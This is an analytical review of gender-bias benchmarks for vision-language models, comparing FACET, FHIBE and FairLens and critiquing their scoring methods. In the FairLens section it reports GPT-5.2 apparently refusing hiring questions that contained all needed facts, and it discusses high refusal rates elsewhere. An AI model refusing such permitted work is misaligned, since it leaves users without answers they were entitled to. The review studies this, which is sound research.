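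Some of the remaining difference is noise. When Weng and colleagues randomly split pictures of the same gender and compared the halves, they got scores of 0.28 to 0.36 on COCO, versus 1.43 between men and women. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, the random splits scored 0.34 to 0.38, about half of the 0.76 measured between the genders. A similar comparison would have made the small YGaps on FACET easier to judge. Surroundings should also matter more in GLIP's task than when a model assesses a person.

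Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring gender's direct effect by editing faces. They used an image generator to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, leaving the background, clothes and pose unchanged. When models compared two versions of a photograph, for instance by choosing who earned more, the researchers repeated each question with the order reversed to exclude answers that depended on the order.

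The models still tended to choose the male version as the higher earner and the female version as the safer person to approach. The five models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both newer than those in the FACET experiment. The result is good evidence that surroundings don't explain all gender differences in such judgments, but it provides little evidence about how models recognise professions. The edits may also have introduced other small changes, which is why Hirota and colleagues avoided image generators.

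#### Can gender be separated from everything else?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the idea of a direct effect of sex. Causal models treat sex as a trait that influences things such as a person's choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. If so, changing a person's sex in the model while holding all the supposed effects fixed doesn't measure sex discrimination in the usual sense.

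This objection partly applies to FACET. Annotators judged gender by "stereotypically" male or female attributes, which may include clothes and hair. If a researcher treats a dress as part of the surroundings, the direct effect excludes one of the attributes that led the annotator to label the person a woman. The face-only edits separate gender from surroundings differently, since they leave the clothes unchanged.

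The objection is less convincing for the colour of a wall or the grass on a sports field. However gender is defined, a model shouldn't judge someone's honesty by the wallpaper behind them. For clothes, hair and posture, researchers can at best state what stayed fixed and avoid calling the result the effect of gender in general.

### The proposed combined score

Hirota and colleagues think it is practically impossible to build a benchmark without spurious features, because nobody can label and balance every detail of a photograph. They recommend reporting each bias score together with how much it changes under edits. They also suggest combining the two:

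combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

The weight α determines how heavily the score penalises instability. The paper's example treats a model with a YGap of 0.05 and an average change of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a change of 50%. But with α = 1 and the changes written as fractions, the combined score is 0.055 for the stable model and 0.045 for the unstable one, so the unstable model looks better. The stable model looks better only if α is greater than 2, and the paper doesn't say how to choose α.

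The formula becomes clearer if we substitute the definition of relative change. The original bias cancels, which leaves:

combined score = size of the original gap + α × size of the change in the gap

This avoids the problem with small gaps, because the change is now measured in points. But it penalises a change in either direction. Masking 30% of objects reduced the size of LLaVA-1.5's YGap from 1.62 to 0.73 points. With α = 1, its combined score for this edit is 1.62 + 0.89 = 2.51, higher than the gap before or after masking.

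The combined score can therefore favour the model with the larger direct effect. Suppose one model has a gap of 5 points that comes entirely from backgrounds and disappears when they are blurred. Its combined score is 5 + 5α. A second model has the same gap because it responds to gender itself, so blurring changes nothing and its score is 5. For any positive α, the second model is ranked as less biased, even though only that model has the effect Hirota and colleagues set out to measure.

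Their simpler recommendation, to report bias and sensitivity side by side, is much better. The results would be even more informative if they also included the sign of each gap before and after the edit, the change in percentage points and a margin of error.

### Models that decline to answer

YGap has become harder to use since the FACET experiment, because many newer models won't judge strangers' personalities or abilities. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), Hirota, Boone and colleagues tested models on a sample from the benchmark that supplied the YGap questions. GPT-5 declined or answered "unsure" 97% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 98%, and three open models between 71% and 90%.

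The researchers count all of these replies as refusals that make the test unreliable, though "unsure" is usually the right answer to such a question. If a model almost never answers "yes", its YGap will be close to zero and the relative change after an edit will be meaningless. Rarely answering "yes" is a good result on these questions, but it doesn't show whether gender affects the model's other answers.

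Their alternative is to present a face photograph as the user's own and ask for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. They then compare the characters' jobs and other attributes between male and female users. No model refused, and all showed differences. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote about mechanics more often for men and nurses more often for women. On a scale from 0 (no gender difference) to 100 (the maximum), GPT-5 scored 14.5 and the worst open model scored 48.0.

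The photographs mostly show faces, so there is little background to distort the result. The researchers also checked one model's sensitivity to surroundings by comparing the words it used for face pictures and for ordinary scenes. Its vocabulary differed less between the two when it wrote stories than when it described the pictures, which is unsurprising because a description has to mention the scene. They didn't measure whether the bias score itself would change. The bias test also concerns how a model treats its user, so it can't replace a test of whether the model recognises a nurse in a photograph.

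## Two benchmarks built on other assumptions

Experiments on FACET assume that a stranger can judge someone's gender well enough from a photograph, and that a model should name the person's profession. FHIBE, a dataset from Sony AI, instead uses what people say about themselves. FairLens, a set of questions about faces, counts naming a profession as a mistake when the picture shows only a face.

### How Sony AI collected FHIBE

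Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts it with the usual image collections, which companies and researchers scraped from the internet, mostly without consent or payment. FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who come from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

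According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony obtained the images through four outside vendors, chosen from ten candidates, who recruited participants. Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test, and live outside mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, but their privacy laws are a likely one. Vendors had to pay participants at least the minimum wage in their country of residence.

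Participants took new pictures or sent in old ones, so the photographs date from 2011 to 2024. Their choice of subject was limited. According to Sony AI's *Data Card*, the vendors had to meet specifications for the whole collection, which covered people's age, pronouns and ancestry as well as their poses and the objects they handled.

Everyone identifiable in a picture had to sign a consent form. Recruiters had to tell people that their photographs would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw later and keep their pay. If someone does, Sony replaces their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. It can't undo papers or software that others have already produced with the data.

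### What self-reported labels make possible

FHIBE's participants stated their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, and described what they were doing in each picture. The companion document, Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), explains that quality checkers could correct visible details such as hairstyle or pose but not participants' pronouns or age. Nobody could verify those, so the dataset contains them as reported.

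Pronouns aren't quite the same as gender, but the people in the pictures state their own, which answers the objection that strangers assigned FACET's gender labels. Self-reporting also changes who is in each group. Someone in a mask or helmet can still state their pronouns, and a woman whom strangers take for a man is still grouped with women, so researchers can test whether models do worse on women like her.

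Self-reported labels also let researchers measure misgendering. If CLIP and a FACET annotator both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, FACET counts CLIP as correct. FHIBE would count this as an error because it compares CLIP's answer with her self-reported label. The dataset creators' blog post, *FHIBE*, reports that CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyle and presentation.

The FHIBE paper also tested BLIP-2, a generative model from 2023. The model disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural places and more often linked them to crime. The association with rural places could partly reflect where those people took their pictures. Researchers can check this because FHIBE's participants also reported the type of scene.

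None of these results shows whether a model recognises professions equally well for men and women. FHIBE can't be used to measure that as it stands, because participants weren't asked what they do for a living.

### FACET and FHIBE compared

| | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of images | A photo company | Paid participants |
| Source of gender label | Annotator's judgment of appearance | The person's own pronouns |
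| Photographs | 31,702 | 10,318 |
| People | 49,551 | 1,981 |
| Professions | 52 classes, mostly occupations | No labels |
| Withdrawal by people pictured | No stated procedure | At any time |
| Commercial use | No | Yes, for evaluation and reducing bias |

Gustafson and colleagues gave FACET's annotators no way to withdraw their data either, whereas FHIBE's annotators can have their personal details removed.

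FHIBE's main drawback is its small size. It has one twenty-fifth as many people as FACET, and about six photographs of each main participant, which give less information than photographs of six different people would. If a model's results on two photographs of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 10,318 photographs would give about as much information as 2,950 photographs of different people.

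That's still enough people to compare all men with all women. At a recall of 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3.6 points. But it would be far too few to compare men and women within each profession. Even if every participant belonged to one of FACET's classes, the average class would have 38 people, about 19 of them women.

FHIBE also has fewer natural scenes of work. Each photograph shows one or two consenting people, and many were commissioned. To protect privacy, Sony redacted badges, medical records, lit computer screens and writing on whiteboards, and it excluded pictures with prominent logos. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the best evidence of what someone does, such as a nurse's badge or the lesson on a teacher's whiteboard.

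Users may add their own annotations, so someone could label the professions in FHIBE afterwards, but they would be guessing from appearance, as FACET's annotators did, with fewer clues. They would also have to check the licence, because the datasheet forbids inferring features that can't be observed, such as gender, and forbids using the images to evaluate certain high-risk applications in settings such as work and education. It's unclear whether asking a model for someone's profession would be allowed. Even repeating the CLIP misgendering test might need permission, since the model has to predict gender.

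#### The cost of asking people

FHIBE gives some idea of what self-reported labels would have cost Meta. Sony spent about $308,500 collecting the images, or $156 per person. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the work of 25 staff.

Collecting pictures of 50 women for each of the 13 FACET classes that have fewer would cost about $101,000 at FHIBE's rate, plus the fixed costs. The actual cost would be higher because female carpenters are harder to recruit than people in general, but a company like Meta could afford it. The women could also state their own occupations, which would help even more with doctors and nurses, where FACET's profession labels are least certain.

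#### A test set that can change

The right to withdraw makes exact replication harder. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated in October, ended all earlier licences for FHIBE and required users to delete their copies. Researchers must now download the dataset from Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform.

Small changes to the dataset shouldn't affect results much. If Sony replaced 1% of the photographs, a model's overall recall could change by at most one point. The gap between men and women could change by about two points if all the replaced photographs came from one group. Letting people change their minds seems worth that much variation, as long as researchers report which version of the dataset they used.

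### How FairLens works

Khazaie and colleagues published FairLens in September 2026. FairLens uses 1,505 pictures of real faces, with almost all of the scene cropped out. The pictures come from UTKFace, an older dataset, and show 855 men and 650 women aged 25 to 65. The researchers asked eight models the same 69 questions about each face, for a total of 103,845 answers per model.

Of these questions, 38 are multiple-choice. In 17 of them, the answer doesn't depend on the person's face, usually because the question includes the relevant facts. One is whether to interview a candidate who has the experience and qualifications for the job, and the right answer is "yes" whatever the candidate looks like. The other 21 are about something a face can't show, such as whether a healthcare worker is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor, so the right answer is "cannot tell".

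Khazaie and colleagues report four measures:

- Soundness is the share of multiple-choice answers that match the right answer, including "cannot tell" where that is right.
- The demographic parity gap compares how often different groups get an adverse answer, such as "suspect" or a refusal to interview. It is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's.
- Demographic association concerns questions about a role or status that a face can't reveal. The association rate is how often the model answers anything other than "cannot tell", and the association gap is the largest difference in this rate between groups.
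- The open-ended bias rate comes from the 31 questions without fixed options. A language model reads the replies and flags those it considers biased.

The table shows averages over the three domains of hiring, law and healthcare. Gaps are in percentage points and the other figures in percent.

| Model | Soundness | Parity gap | Association rate | Association gap | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
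| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 2.7 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 |

### Unwarranted answers to everyone

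Llama-3.2-Vision is the clearest example of the paper's main finding, that unwarranted inference is a bigger problem than unequal treatment. It assigned a role or status 99% of the time when it should have declined. Because it did this to every group, it has the smallest association gap of the eight models and would look the fairest if judged by that gap alone.

The paper describes the 99% as the share of questions that can't be answered from the model's input, but the association rate covers only 14 of the 21 unanswerable questions. The seven it leaves out include whether someone poses a security threat.

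Llama's soundness was low both because it failed to decline and because it got answerable questions wrong. A model that never declined but got all 17 answerable questions right would score 71% in hiring, 11% in law and 13% in healthcare. Llama scored 54%, 7% and 4%. The only answerable question of the eight in healthcare states that the person is a qualified doctor in a recognised hospital and asks whether the model would trust their medical advice. Llama's healthcare score implies that it said "yes" for at most 35% of the faces.

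GPT-5.2, by contrast, rarely guessed at people's roles, but its hiring score was only 67%, so it too must have missed some questions that supply the answer. It may have refused to discuss hiring a stranger from a photograph, which is a mistake when the question contains everything the model needs. Such a refusal would lower the score because a reply that fits none of the options counts as unsound.

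Low parity gaps can hide large relative differences. In hiring, Qwen3-VL gave an adverse answer to 1.4% of questions about men and 0.3% of those about women. The gap is only 1.1 points, but men got such answers 4.8 times as often. Ratios can also mislead when they rest on very few answers. InternVL3's adverse rate in healthcare was 0.9% for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a ratio of nine. With six relevant questions for each of 171 Asian faces, 0.1% is about one answer, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

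### What FairLens leaves out

The association gap has a serious weakness, because it measures how often a model assigns a role to each group but not which role. If a model answers a question by calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, its association rate on that question is 100% for both groups, so the gap is zero. The parity gap also misses the stereotype, because neither "doctor" nor "nurse" counts as an adverse answer. Soundness shows that the model should have declined to answer, but not that it sorted people by gender. FACET would detect the stereotype, because the model's recall for nurses would be 100% for women and 0% for men.

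Some of the expected answers are also debatable. The benchmark accepts only "cannot tell" when it asks whether someone looks suspicious in a public place, but "no" seems at least as good. A model also gets no credit for answering "healthy" when asked whether a person appears healthy or sick. The association rate therefore mixes harmless answers with damaging ones. Still, Llama gave adverse answers to 46% of the relevant healthcare questions about women and 58% of those about men.

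In the doctor-or-nurse question, the model has to choose which job is "more likely". Nurses outnumber doctors in most countries, so a model could answer "nurse" for every face without relying on appearance. FairLens would still count every answer as a failure. Khazaie and colleagues could avoid this by asking which job the person has.

The open-ended bias rate is the hardest measure to interpret. Some questions ask the model to list features that might make someone wrongly seem threatening. A model that complies has to talk about appearance, and the judging model may flag it for doing so. The rate was higher for men than for women in all three domains, for example 18.6% against 15.1% in hiring.

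FairLens also uses UTKFace's labels, which allow only two genders. FHIBE could help, because it includes 10,941 cropped faces of people who stated their own pronouns, and the FairLens questions work with any labelled set of faces. Sony's restrictions on using FHIBE to evaluate tools for work and law might prevent this.

### The same person under both rules

A photograph might show someone in scrubs beside a hospital bed. A FACET annotator has labelled the person a nurse, with no secondary class. A researcher could show a model the whole photograph and ask for the profession, then crop it to the face and ask the FairLens question about doctors and nurses.

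| Answer | Whole photograph, FACET | Face alone, FairLens |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | Right | Wrong |
| "Doctor" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Cannot tell" | Miss | Right |

The two rules are partly compatible because cropping the photograph to the face removes the scrubs and the bed. A model satisfies both rules if it outputs "nurse" for the full photograph and "cannot tell" for the face. If it outputs "nurse" for both, the answer for the face can't be based on the clothes or the room, and might be based on the person's apparent gender.

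But scrubs don't show whether someone is a nurse or a doctor either, which is why FACET allows two classes per person. By the reasoning behind FairLens, a model that can't tell the two apart should answer that it can't, even when it is given the whole photograph. This conflict doesn't arise for guitarists, because FACET counts anyone playing a guitar as a guitarist.

#### Equal recall with and without evidence

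A correct guess raises a model's recall whether or not the picture supports it. Suppose a hypothetical test set has pictures of 100 male and 100 female nurses. In 60 pictures of each gender, a readable badge identifies the person as a nurse. The other 40 of each show only plain scrubs.

| Model's rule | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "nurse" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
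| Says "nurse" only if there is a badge | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Guesses for men, needs a badge for women | 100% | 60% | 40 |

The first two models both have a gap of zero, though the first made 80 unsupported guesses and the second made none. FACET would rank the first one higher.

The third model's recall is 40 points higher for men, but it also applied a stricter standard to the pictures of women. A recall gap can therefore come from unequal standards as well as unequal recognition. The remedy here would be to apply the stricter standard to both, which would lower recall for men.

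#### When a model should decline

A fairer test would also label whether each picture contains enough evidence to name the profession. Several annotators could judge this independently. Researchers could then report, separately for men and women, how often a model answers correctly when the evidence is sufficient and how often it declines to answer when it isn't. The first rate would be low for a model that refuses everything, and the second would be low for a model that always answers, including one that tends to say yes.

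A model that declines to guess someone's profession can still describe what the photograph shows. This matters to a blind patient who asks which people in a clinic's staff picture are doctors, because they can't see the scrubs and draw their own conclusion. "Cannot tell" would give them little information, and "the man on the left" could mislead them. "Three people are wearing scrubs, but nothing shows which of them are doctors" is more useful than either answer, but FACET's scoring would give it no credit.
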